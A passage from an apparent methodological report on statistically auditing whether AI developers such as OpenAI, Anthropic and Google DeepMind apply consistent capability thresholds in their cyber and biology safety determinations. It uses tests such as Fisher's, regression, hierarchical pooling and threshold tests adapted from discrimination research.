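| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 | 3 | 0% |

The rates differ by 100 percentage points, but this is based on only six determinations. The auditor therefore needs to know how likely this result would be by chance if both developers declared crossings at the same long-run rate.

### Fisher's exact test

Three of the six models are over a threshold. Fisher's exact test starts by assuming that who developed a model makes no difference, so any three of the six were equally likely to be over it. There are 20 ways to choose three models from six, and only two are as lopsided as the real result, with either all of OpenAI's models or all of Google DeepMind's over a threshold. The probability of a result at least this extreme, called the p-value, is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. Researchers usually call a difference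 statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05, so comparing three models from each developer can never produce a significant difference.

The p-value also depends on how the auditor counts models that a developer treated as over the threshold only as a precaution. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3 Codex as High for this reason, and if the auditor counts it as "not over", the p-value rises to 0.40.

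In general, if developer A declares crossings for $a$ of its $n_A$ models and developer B for $b$ of its $n_B$, the probability of exactly this table, given the total number of crossings, is

$$\frac{\binom{n_A}{a}\binom{n_B}{b}}{\binom{n_A+n_B}{a+b}} .$$

The p-value is the sum of this probability and those of all the other tables that are no more likely.

The test also works for repeated runs of an evaluation. In UK AISI's runs of the 32-step cyber range, the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. If the two models were equally capable, the probability of exactly this split of the nine successes would be $210 \times 120 / 167{,}960$, or 15.0%. Adding the more extreme splits in the same direction gives 18.5%. Adding the equally extreme ones in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.37, so equally capable models would produce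 a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The same success rates in 30 attempts per model would have given a p-value of about 0.04.

### An interval for the difference

A p-value doesn't show how large the difference might be, so the auditor also needs an interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a difference between two independent results:

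$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}, \qquad SE_A = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A}}$$

For the cyber range, this gives a standard error of 21 points and a 95% interval of $30 \pm 42$ points. Mythos Preview's true success rate could be anywhere from 12 points lower than GPT-5.5's to 72 points higher.

The formula relies on a normal approximation that works poorly for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test results for models whose true success rates they knew, using 3 to 100 questions per test. The usual 95% intervals contained the true rate too rarely, only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. The formula fails completely for the six cyber determinations. It gives a difference of exactly 100 points with no uncertainty, because $p(1-p)$ is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1.

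Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for small samples, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible for each developer before updating on the data. For the six determinations, this gives a 95% interval from about 7 to 94 points. For the cyber range, it gives a 90% probability that Mythos Preview has the higher true success rate. This is compatible with the p-value of 0.37, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally capable, not the probability that they are equally capable. Bowyer and colleagues also note that Fisher's test tends to be too cautious with small samples. An auditor who reported only "no significant difference" would leave out that the evidence favours Mythos Preview.

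None of these calculations can explain why rates differ. OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their cyber thresholds differently, which could account for the whole gap between their rates.

### Why raw rates mislead

Developers may also declare crossings at different rates because they build different models. For example, developer A may build mostly large models while developer B builds mostly small ones.

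| Developer | Large models over | Small models over | All models over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 8 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| B | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 8 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |

Developer A's overall rate is 17 percentage points higher only because a larger share of its models are large. Both developers declare crossings for three quarters of their large models and a quarter of their small ones.

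The auditor can correct for this by comparing the developers within each size and then combining the results, a method known as stratification. The standard test for this is the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test. For each group $i$, the auditor works out how many crossings A would be expected to declare if both developers had the same rate. Nine of the 12 large models are over the threshold and A built eight of the 12, so the expected number is $8 \times 9/12 = 6$. For the small models it is $4 \times 3/12 = 1$. If $a_i$ is the number of crossings A actually declared, $e_i$ the expected number and $v_i$ the variance that chance would produce, the test statistic is

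$$\frac{\left(\sum_i (a_i - e_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i} .$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In this example the value is zero, because A declared seven crossings and the expected total is also seven. However, the test can miss a difference that changes direction. If A were stricter about large models and B about small ones, the two differences could cancel out.

Stratification works only as well as the measure of capability used to group the models. Suppose the auditor mislabels a quarter of the models of each size from each developer. On average, A would appear to declare crossings for 68% of "large" models and 45% of "small" ones, compared with 55% and 32% for B. A 13-point gap would remain in both groups, even though the developers apply the same standard. Mislabeling is a realistic concern, given how imprecise the Epoch Capabilities Index is.

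Matched pairs are the extreme case of stratification, with two models in each group. Pairs in which both developers made the same decision give no evidence about which developer is stricter, so the auditor counts only the disagreements. If the developers were equally strict, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. Three disagreements in the same direction therefore have a p-value of $2 \times (1/2)^3 = 0.25$, and it takes six to reach significance, with a p-value of 0.03. Matching Anthropic's and OpenAI's main models over nine months yields only three or four pairs, so the result wouldn't be significant even if the companies disagreed in the same direction on every pair.

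### Regression with capability as a control

Dividing models into large and small discards information about how capable each one is. Logistic regression uses the full capability score. If $p$ is the probability that a developer declares a crossing for model $m$, $C_m$ is the model's capability, and $A$ is 1 for developer A's models and 0 for B's, the auditor fits

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta C_m + \gamma A .$$

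The coefficient $\beta$ shows how quickly the odds of declaring a crossing rise with capability, and $\gamma$ compares the two developers at equal capability. If $\gamma$ is zero, they declare crossings equally often for equally capable models. If it is 0.69, A's odds of declaring a crossing are twice B's. A's probability would then be 67% where B's is 50%, but only 95% where B's is 90%. The auditor can express the result as a difference in rates by using the fitted equation to predict each model's probability twice, once as if A had built it and once as if B had, and averaging the differences.

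The equation assumes that the log-odds rise in a straight line with capability. That is doubtful for developers applying a threshold, since the probability should jump from nearly 0% to nearly 100% around that threshold. For such cases, *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) suggests dividing the capability scale into bands and estimating a separate level for each. With a dozen determinations, though, most bands would contain one model or none.

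### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Researchers who study discrimination in lending and policing face a similar problem. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) warns that comparing decision rates can suggest discrimination where there is none if the researcher lacks information that the decision-maker had. This is called omitted-variable bias. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives an example from police searches. Suppose that evasive behaviour is a good sign that someone is carrying contraband, is more common in one group, and is visible to officers but not to researchers. Fair officers would search that group more often and would look biased in the data.

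Developers likewise see evidence that outsiders don't, such as private laboratory trials and transcripts of attacks that nearly succeeded. If A's private results are more worrying than B's, A may declare more crossings even though both companies apply the same standard. Private evidence can also hide a real difference in standards. If A's results are more worrying but it declares crossings at the same rate as B, A is applying a laxer standard.

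An auditor can't measure hidden evidence but can calculate how much of it would be needed to explain a gap. Jung and colleagues adapt a method for this, which a simplified example can illustrate. Suppose A declares crossings for 70% of its models and B for 40%, although the models are equally capable on public measures. Suppose also that both developers declare a crossing 90% of the time after a worrying private result and 30% of the time otherwise. To explain the whole gap, two thirds of A's models and one sixth of B's would need to have had such a result:

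$$0.3 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.7, \qquad 0.3 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = 0.4$$

The auditor then has to judge whether that is plausible. It might be for cyberattacks if A trained its models heavily on coding and B didn't. If the two companies trained their models in similar ways, a difference in standards would be the more likely explanation.

### Controlling for the wrong variable

An auditor who controls for every recorded variable can remove part of the difference they want to measure. Jung and colleagues illustrate this with an American court case. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began to require a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded many black employees but had little to do with how well people did the job. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have made the racial difference in promotions look smaller, even though the diploma rule caused it.

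Jung and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2.2 million police stops in New York. The odds that an officer would frisk a black or Hispanic pedestrian were about 1.7 times the odds for a white pedestrian. Controlling for everything the officers had recorded before the frisk reduced the ratio to about 1.2. They argue that the lower ratio understates the unjustified difference, because some of those variables had little bearing on whether a person was armed. They propose using all the available information to estimate each person's probability of carrying a weapon, then controlling only for that probability. In artificial data with true ratios of 1.6 and 1.7, the regression with every control found almost no difference, while their method recovered the true ratios almost exactly.

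For AI developers, the equivalent of the diploma could be whether a company has a written threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3 Codex as over its cyber threshold, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Claude Opus 4.6. An auditor who controlled for having a threshold would remove this contrast. That would be right for a study of whether companies follow their own rules, but wrong for a study of whether equally capable models get the same decision.

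For the second kind of study, the auditor should control for dangerous capability, preferably measured by an independent evaluator, and leave out variables that matter only through the company's own choices. The auditor can't use the full method of Jung and colleagues, who could estimate risk from the weapons that officers found, because almost no comparable outcomes exist for AI models and catastrophic harm.

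### How many determinations an audit needs

Miller recommends working out in advance whether a test has enough data to detect the difference of interest. The chance of detecting a real difference is called the test's power. Suppose that A declares crossings for 80% of comparable models and B for 50%. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of determinations needed from each developer is

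$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}\right)^2}{(p_A-p_B)^2} \approx 39 ,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates, 65%. Fisher's test would need about 45, because it is more cautious. Four main models in nine months is a typical pace for a leading developer, and at that rate it would take more than seven years to accumulate 39 determinations in one domain. By then the developers would probably have rewritten their thresholds several times.

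With ten determinations from each developer, Fisher's test would detect this 30-point difference only about 13% of the time. When it did, it would overstate the difference, because the smallest significant gap at this sample size is 50 points. An auditor who published only significant results would therefore miss most real differences of this size and overstate the rest.

### Models from the same family

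These calculations assume that each determination is independent, which is rarely true of models from the same developer, because successive models often share training data, tests and the people who judge the results. For example, OpenAI made its biology determinations for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 a month apart and on the same grounds, so an auditor who counts them as two independent decisions gives the same judgement double weight.

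Miller gives the example of a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together, and accounting for this triples the standard error. If the items in a group always gave the same result, each group would count as only one observation.

The design effect is a simple way to estimate the loss. For groups of average size $\bar n$ whose results have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, it is

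$$1 + \rho(\bar n - 1) .$$

Suppose a developer has made 12 determinations, one for each model in three families of four, and the correlation within each family is 0.6. The design effect is 2.8, so the 12 determinations provide about as much information as four independent ones. With the same design effect, the audit that needed 39 determinations from each developer would need about 109.

Nobody has measured this correlation for determinations, but there is evidence that models make similar mistakes. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that interpret images and text. The correlation between two models' results on individual questions averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. By the paper's measure, the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent ones. Determinations could be more or less correlated than answers to questions, so these figures aren't a substitute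 for $\rho$.

In a regression, the auditor can account for model families by giving each its own baseline. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual tests, did this and noted that confidence intervals would otherwise be too narrow. But a correction based on few groups is unreliable. According to *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing models' cultural values, the usual advice is to have about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, tests that should give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. A comparison of two developers is unlikely to include even 11 families.

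### When the regression breaks down

Small samples can also make logistic regression impossible to fit in the usual way. Suppose a developer has declared a crossing for every model that scores above 155 on the capability index and for none below. A steeper curve always fits these decisions better, so the best estimate of $\beta$ is infinite. This problem, called perfect separation, also occurs when the developer's name alone predicts every decision, as in the six cyber determinations by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The estimate of $\gamma$ is then infinite.

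Separation is common in small samples. *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024), a paper on clinical trials, found it in 18% of simulated trials with 49 participants, 3.4% of those with 98, and none with 490. It is likely to be more common in an audit of thresholds, because a developer that applied a sharp threshold perfectly to accurate capability scores would always produce separated data, which would make the regression fail.

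An auditor could easily overlook the problem because, as *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) explains, statistical software typically reports finite but meaningless estimates and standard errors when the true estimate is infinite. An auditor should therefore check for separation before fitting the model.

The usual remedy is Firth's method, which penalises extreme coefficients and so always produces a finite estimate, but on its own it can distort the predicted rates. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) describes a correction that adjusts the intercept $\alpha$ until the average predicted probability matches the observed rate. An auditor who wants a difference in rates should use both Firth's method and this correction. The result will still depend heavily on the penalty, because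 an auditor can learn from separated data that a coefficient is large but not how large.

### Partial pooling across developers

An auditor comparing several developers could estimate each one's rate separately or combine them all into one industry rate. Separate estimates are very noisy for developers with few determinations, while a single rate hides the differences the auditor is looking for. *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2023) describes hierarchical models as a compromise between the two. These models assume that the developers' rates vary around a common average, and they use partial pooling, which pulls each estimate towards that average, more strongly when the developer has little data.

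In a simple version, the auditor gives the industry average $m$ the weight of $k$ determinations. If developer $d$ has declared $x_d$ crossings for $n_d$ models, its estimated rate is

$$\frac{x_d + k m}{n_d + k} .$$

Suppose the average is 50% and $k$ is 6. A developer that declared a threshold crossed in two out of two decisions has a raw rate of 100%, but its estimate is 62.5%. Another that did so in 16 out of 20 has a raw rate of 80% and an estimate of 73%. The second developer ranks higher by the estimate, which is reasonable because two decisions are weak evidence that a company is unusually strict.

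A full hierarchical model estimates $k$ from how much the developers differ. With only five or six developers, the estimate will be imprecise, so the auditor should report results for several plausible values of $k$.

Partial pooling reduces the number of large differences that are only noise, as *Rapid and Scalable Bayesian AB Testing* (2023) reports from online experiments. But it also pulls the developers' estimated rates closer together than their raw rates. An auditor who cited similar pooled estimates as evidence of consistency would be relying partly on an effect of the method. The auditor should look instead at the model's estimate of how much rates vary between developers, and at the uncertainty in that estimate.

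### Why finding no difference doesn't show consistency

Suppose that A and B each declare crossings for five of ten comparable models. The difference is zero and the p-value is 1, but the 95% interval is

$$0 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10}} \approx \pm 44 \text{ percentage points} .$$

An ordinary significance test assumes that two developers declare thresholds crossed at the same rate and looks for evidence against that. An audit with too little data will therefore tend to find no difference, even if developer A's true rate is 70% and developer B's is 30%.

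Equivalence testing requires evidence that the developers' rates are similar, whereas an ordinary test requires evidence that they differ. The auditor chooses a margin, the largest difference in rates that would be too small to matter, and concludes that the developers are equivalent only if the evidence rules out a larger difference in either direction. At the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie within the margin. If each developer declared five crossings out of ten, that interval would be about ±37 percentage points, so the developers would count as equivalent only if the margin were wider than that.

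The auditor should fix the margin before seeing the results, since otherwise they could easily choose one just wide enough for the developers to pass. It helps to express the margin as a number of decisions. For a company that releases five main models a year, a margin of 20 percentage points is one extra declaration a year. The table shows how many determinations each developer would need for an 80% chance of passing if both had a true rate of 50%.

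| Margin | Determinations needed from each developer |
|---|---|
| 30 points | 48 |
| 20 points | 108 |
| 10 points | 429 |

Even a convincing result would show only that the developers have similar rates for the models in the sample. Suppose developer A applies a threshold of 60 and developer B applies one of 75. If every model scored below 60, neither developer would declare a crossing, and their rates would be identical however many models the auditor included. Their decisions would differ only for models scoring between 60 and 75, so the sample has to include these borderline cases.

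Developers can't produce hundreds of comparable models, but in a shared-file exercise the auditor could compare their decisions file by file. Miller recommends such paired comparisons because both sides face the same easy and hard cases, which removes much of the noise. If each company declared crossings for half the files and they agreed on three quarters of them, about 54 files would give a margin of 20 points.

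## How to infer the threshold a developer applies in practice

Two developers can flag the same share of their models and still apply different thresholds. Flagging a model means treating it as at or over the threshold, whether as a confirmed crossing or as a precaution. Suppose developer A's threshold is 150 on the capability index and its four models score 146, 149, 151 and 153. Developer B's threshold is 154 and its models score 150, 153, 155 and 157. Each developer flags two of its four models. If B lowered its threshold to 150, it would flag all four. The two developers would then apply the same threshold, but A would flag 50% of its models and B would flag 100%.

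To compare standards, an auditor therefore has to estimate the applied threshold $t_d$ itself.

### Bracketing

The simplest estimate uses each developer's most capable unflagged model and least capable flagged model. If the developer applies a single threshold to accurate scores, the threshold must be above the first model's score and no higher than the second's. A's threshold would then be between 149 and 151, and B's between 153 and 155. These ranges don't overlap, so the thresholds would differ even though the two developers flag models at equal rates.

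OpenAI's 2025 biology decisions provide a real example of a bracket. In April, the company's Safety Advisory Group determined that o3 and o4-mini didn't reach High in any category. That decision also covers o3-pro, which was released in June and uses the same underlying model as o3. OpenAI flagged ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The table uses the later edition of Epoch AI's index, so some scores differ slightly from those in the earlier table of determinations. A dash means that the auditor still needs a model with both a score and a determination.

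| Domain | Developer | Most capable unflagged model | Least capable flagged model | Applied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower level | Anthropic | – | Claude Opus 4 (143.0) | At most 143.0 |
| Biology, lower level | OpenAI | o3-pro (147.5) | GPT-5 (150.0) | 147.5 to 150.0 |
| Biology, lower level | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | – | Above 153.1 |
| Cyber, lower level | OpenAI | GPT-5 (150.0) | GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) | 150.0 to 156.2 |
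| Cyber, lower level | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro (154.6) | – | Above 154.6 |

The biology brackets show that Anthropic is the strictest of the three companies and Google DeepMind the most lenient. OpenAI's threshold is at least 3.1 points below Google DeepMind's, equivalent to a little under three months of progress at the frontier.

The two companies' cyber brackets overlap, so a common threshold of 155.5 would fit every decision by both, even though OpenAI flagged all of its models in the previous section's comparison and Google DeepMind flagged none. Google DeepMind decided in August 2026 that Gemini 3.7 Flash was below its cyber threshold, so if that model scored above 156.2, the brackets would no longer overlap and no common threshold would fit. OpenAI's determinations for the models it released between GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 Codex would also narrow its bracket.

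### Testing the biology brackets

Measurement error makes the lower end of OpenAI's bracket uncertain. The 90% interval for o3-pro runs from 146.0 to 151.3, so this unflagged model may be more capable than GPT-5. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *o3-pro* page listed its score as 147. The auditor can reduce the uncertainty by using o3 instead, which is the model OpenAI assessed. It scores 147.1, and its interval ends at 148.5, below GPT-5.

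The difference from Google DeepMind passes this check. Epoch AI fixes GPT-5's score at 150, so another model's interval shows how uncertain its distance from GPT-5 is. Gemini 3 Pro's interval, 151.3 to 155.1, lies entirely above 150.

Skill in biology is a more serious problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes tests by SecureBio, which ran each evaluation ten times on GPT-5 and o3.

| Test | o3 (unflagged) | GPT-5 (flagged) |
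|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 42.0% | 41.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 58.3% | 53.7% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 49.2% | 48.0% |
| World Class Biology | 44.1% | 47.6% |

GPT-5 was about as good at biology as o3, although it scored three points higher on the general index. If we used virology scores instead, OpenAI's bracket would be reversed, because o3, which OpenAI didn't flag, scored slightly higher than GPT-5, which it did. The difference is within the noise, but the results don't support the idea that OpenAI flagged GPT-5 because it was better at biology.

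OpenAI's explanation fits these results. The company wrote that GPT-5 was still "on the cusp" of High and that it flagged the model mainly to prepare the organisation for more capable updates. It had planned for this since at least June, when its executives told reporters that they expected some successors of o3 to reach High, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). A policy of flagging every flagship model from July onwards, regardless of capability, would have produced the same bracket.

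GPT-5 mini could help distinguish the two explanations. OpenAI released it with GPT-5, and it scores 145.9, lower than o3. If OpenAI left it unflagged, capability still mattered after July. If OpenAI flagged it, no single threshold on the index fits the company's decisions.

The brackets also depend on what the auditor counts as a flag. OpenAI flagged GPT-5 as a precaution, so that flag sets no upper limit on the capability level at which the company would consider a crossing proven. Google DeepMind left Gemini 3 Pro unflagged but kept its biology safeguards on, and according to ConductAtlas it did the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company's policy is to apply safeguards before a model reaches a critical capability level (Google DeepMind, 2025).

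| What counts as a flag in biology | OpenAI's threshold | Google DeepMind's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as over the threshold | 147.5 to 150.0 | Above 153.1 |
| Confirming that the model crossed it | Above 150.0 | Above 153.1 |
| Applying biology safeguards | At most 150.0 | At most 153.1 |

The companies' thresholds differ under the first definition but could be the same under the other two. The first is the right one for an audit of determinations, but the third is better for judging how well the public is protected. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains, so an auditor of its later models has to decide whether reaching one of those counts as a flag.

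### Estimating the threshold with a regression

Bracketing ignores every model except the two at the edges, and a single odd decision can turn the bracket upside down. A logistic regression uses all the models and tolerates some inconsistency. If $p$ is the probability that developer $d$ flags a model with capability $C$, the auditor fits

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a_d + bC .$$

The applied threshold is the capability at which the developer is equally likely to flag the model or not. The log-odds are then zero, so

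$$t_d = -\frac{a_d}{b} .$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.5 and the intercepts are −75 for developer A and −77 for developer B. The thresholds are then $75/0.5 = 150$ and $77/0.5 = 154$. At a capability of 150, A flags half of its models and B flags 12%. An auditor using the previous section's regression, which is equivalent, would report that A's odds of flagging a model are about seven times B's. Dividing the difference in log-odds, which is 2, by $b$ gives the difference between the thresholds, which is four index points, or between three and four months of progress.

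Gaebler and Goel use the same curve to describe decision-makers who don't apply a threshold perfectly, and call its midpoint a "soft" threshold. A larger $b$ makes the threshold sharper, and as $b$ approaches infinity the curve becomes an exact cut-off. If $b$ is 0.5, a developer's probability of flagging a model rises from 10% to 90% over almost nine index points. That threshold would be very imprecise, since nine points is more than seven months of progress.

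The method assumes that both developers have the same $b$. If A's decisions follow capability closely and B's only loosely, the two curves cross, so the developer that is stricter at one level of capability is more lenient at another. The method also assumes that the index measures the relevant danger and that each threshold stays fixed over the period. The last assumption is doubtful because the developers rewrote their frameworks.

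Errors in the capability scores do more harm than they might seem to. Suppose A and B both have a true threshold of 150, but A's models average 145 and B's average 155. If a fifth of the variation in each developer's scores is measurement error, the regression will place each threshold too far from that developer's average model:

$$145 + \frac{150-145}{0.8} = 151.25, \qquad 155 + \frac{150-155}{0.8} = 148.75 .$$

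The auditor would report a 2.5-point gap that doesn't exist, and the developer with the more capable models would look stricter. Comparing developers whose models span the same capability range avoids most of this error.

If perfect separation makes the regression fail, the data still restrict the threshold to the bracket, so the auditor loses no information by using the simpler method. If a developer has never flagged a model, as with Google DeepMind in biology, neither method can give an upper limit.

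### Outcome tests and infra-marginality

Both methods so far need a capability score for each model. Researchers who study discrimination often lack a comparable score for each person, so they look at what happened after the decision. The economist Gary Becker proposed this approach, called the outcome test, for lending. If a bank's black borrowers repay their loans more often than its white borrowers, the bank has probably demanded more of black applicants.

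An auditor could apply the outcome test to AI developers by checking how often the models they flag later turn out to be dangerous. If later evidence confirmed 90% of developer A's flags and 60% of developer B's, the auditor would conclude that B flags models on weaker evidence and so applies the lower threshold.

That conclusion could be wrong. Suppose both developers flag any model with at least a 50% chance of being dangerous. Developer A releases models rarely and each is a large step up, so its flagged models all have a 90% chance of being dangerous. Developer B releases small updates often, and its flagged models have a 60% chance. The confirmation rates will be about 90% and 60%, although both developers use the same threshold. This problem, called infra-marginality, arises because the confirmation rate is an average over all flagged models, not just those near the threshold.

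Comparing flag rates as well doesn't always help. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes two hypothetical situations in which police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches, respectively. In the first situation, officers search red drivers when the chance of contraband is at least 30% and blue drivers when it is at least 35%, so they are stricter towards red drivers. In the second, the thresholds are 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, so they are stricter towards blue drivers. Since all four rates are the same in both situations, nobody could use them to work out which group the officers treat more strictly.

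### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues developed the threshold test to estimate the thresholds directly. It starts from a simplified account of a traffic stop:

1. The officer judges the probability $p$ that the driver is carrying contraband. This probability varies between drivers, and its distribution depends on the driver's race $r$ and the police department $d$.
2. The officer searches the driver if $p$ is at least $t_{rd}$, the department's threshold for that race.
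3. If the officer searches, the probability of finding contraband is $p$.

The search rate is then the share of the distribution above the threshold, and the success rate is the average of $p$ within that share. Each combination of race and department has three unknowns (the threshold, the average risk, and how widely the risk varies) but only two observations, the search rate and the success rate. With four racial groups and 100 departments, there would be 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations.

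To close this gap, the researchers assume that the average risk in each combination of race and department is the sum of a race effect and a department effect, on the log-odds scale. They make a similar assumption about the variation. This leaves 606 unknowns, which a Bayesian model estimates together, using partial pooling to make the estimates for departments with few stops more stable.

They applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014.

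| Driver's race | Search rate | Success rate | Estimated threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14% to 16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3% to 10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5% to 8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11% to 16% |

Officers searched black and Hispanic drivers on much weaker evidence than white drivers. Search success rates for black and white drivers are only three percentage points apart, but the estimated threshold for white drivers is about twice the threshold for black drivers.

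The outcome test and the threshold test give opposite results for the city of Raleigh. Police searched 4% of black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% of the searches of black drivers and 13% of the searches of white drivers. The lower success rate for white drivers suggests bias against them under the outcome test. The threshold test gives a threshold of 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias against black drivers. The researchers think infra-marginality explains the conflict. Stops of black drivers were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband, and these searches would have raised the success rate for black drivers.

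The results held up when the researchers split the data by year, time of day, age and gender. When they replaced race with the day of the week or the season, where they expected no discrimination, they found only small differences. But they couldn't see which offence an officer suspected. If officers reasonably apply a lower threshold to suspected cocaine than to marijuana, and suspect cocaine more often in one group, the test would wrongly show discrimination.

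The absolute thresholds are less robust than their order. When the researchers counted only searches based on probable cause, a stricter legal standard, the threshold rose, as they expected, from 15% to 40% for white drivers and from 7% to 8% for black drivers. A figure such as 15% therefore means little without a definition of the decision it applies to. A threshold for flags in biology likewise depends on which of the three definitions of a flag is used.

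### A faster version and a simpler test

The original model is slow to fit, and an analyst has to run it dozens of times to check its robustness. Pierson and colleagues sped it up by describing risk with a different family of distributions. They assume that officers see a single signal, which is higher on average for people with a weapon than for people without one but varies equally in both groups. The calculations then reduce to normal distributions. On 2.7 million stops of pedestrians in New York, this cut the fitting time from nearly two hours to under a minute, and the thresholds correlated at 0.95 with the original model's.

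The researchers also adapted the test to cases in which they can't see negative decisions. The New York data include only people the police stopped, so the researchers used census figures to estimate whom officers had encountered. An auditor faces the same problem when a developer publishes only some of its determinations.

In robustness checks on simulated data, adding random variation to the thresholds steadily lowered the estimated thresholds. The gap between racial groups persisted because the variation affected all of them. In an audit of AI developers, though, if one developer made noisier decisions than another, its threshold could look lower even if the two were equal.

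Gaebler and Goel later criticised the threshold test, both versions of which Goel had worked on. They point out that the results depend on the exact form of the model and that the data alone don't determine the thresholds. Their own, simpler test combines the decision rate and the success rate, and gives an answer only when both support the same conclusion. In an audit, if A flags models more often than B and later evidence confirms a smaller share of A's flags, A applies the lower threshold.

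This provably works if the share of models that come from A either rises steadily or falls steadily as risk increases. One developer's models are then riskier overall. If A's models are less risky, a higher flag rate for A can only come from a lower threshold. If A's models are riskier, A's flags would succeed more often with equal thresholds, so a lower success rate can only come from a lower threshold. The auditor doesn't need to know whose models are riskier, because at least one of the two comparisons is always right.

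In data on 2.8 million police stops by 56 Californian agencies in 2022, the new test indicated discrimination against black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32. It was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test indicated that about a third of the agencies had searched white people on weaker evidence than black people, which contradicts most other research. The new test shows which group faces the lower threshold but not how much lower it is.

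Its condition held approximately in data on lending, law schools, bail and policing, but it could easily fail for AI developers. Suppose developers A and B both apply a threshold of 50%. Seven of A's ten models have a 5% chance of being dangerous, and the other three have a 90% chance. Four of B's ten models have a 40% chance, and the other six have a 60% chance.

| Developer | Models flagged | Expected confirmation rate | True threshold |
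|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 90% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 50% |

B flags more models and later evidence confirms fewer of its flags, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that B has the lower threshold. The condition fails because A has all the safest models and all the most dangerous ones. A company that releases rarely and in large steps could produce this pattern.

### What could serve as an outcome for an AI model

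Nothing shows whether a model has a dangerous capability as clearly as a police search shows whether a car contains contraband, but independent retests, later reclassifications and incidents come close.

An independent retest is the most promising option. An evaluator can retest unflagged models as well as flagged ones, whereas police learn nothing about the cars they don't search. With results for both groups, the evaluator no longer has to guess how risk is distributed and can compare models just above and just below each developer's threshold, which removes the problem of infra-marginality. But a retest measures capability again and may share the first test's weaknesses.

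Later reclassifications are rare. Among the precautionary determinations in the earlier table, OpenAI later confirmed that Astra had crossed its threshold, while Google DeepMind rewrote its threshold after its first decision and then decided that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was below it. The developer also makes the second decision itself, so a company that dislikes admitting mistakes will appear to have a high confirmation rate.

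Incidents are the form of evidence closest to real harm. A serious attack using a model the developer had not flagged would be strong evidence that its threshold was too high or its tests too weak. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that such events happen in cybersecurity. But the number of incidents also depends on how many people use a model and whether anyone traces attacks to it. In biology, even a threshold that was far too high might lead to no incidents for years.

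Safeguards also distort incident counts, because a developer adds them to the models it flags. Suppose a flagged model would have an 80% chance of causing an incident without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent 95% of incidents, which lowers the chance to 4%. An unflagged model with a 10% chance and no safeguards would then look more dangerous than the flagged one. If another developer flagged an equally dangerous model but its safeguards prevented only half of incidents, the chance would be 40%. An auditor who compared 4% with 40% would conclude that the first developer flags models on weaker evidence, when the difference comes entirely from its more effective safeguards.

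Retests of a model's public version can also fail to measure its ability, because safeguards may block its answers. With its safeguards on, GPT-5 refused every prompt in SecureBio's tests of agents and long-form answers. SecureBio therefore also tested a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained not to refuse. It performed about as well as o3's helpful-only version.

Even the helpful-only version is an imperfect substitute for the public one. On multiple-choice questions, which the public version of GPT-5 rarely refused, the helpful-only version scored lower on some tests, including one on human pathogens (42.9% against 53.7%). Removing refusals may have reduced the model's ability, or the versions may have differed in other ways, since SecureBio lists them under dates 13 days apart. An evaluator should test both and use the higher score wherever the public version answers.

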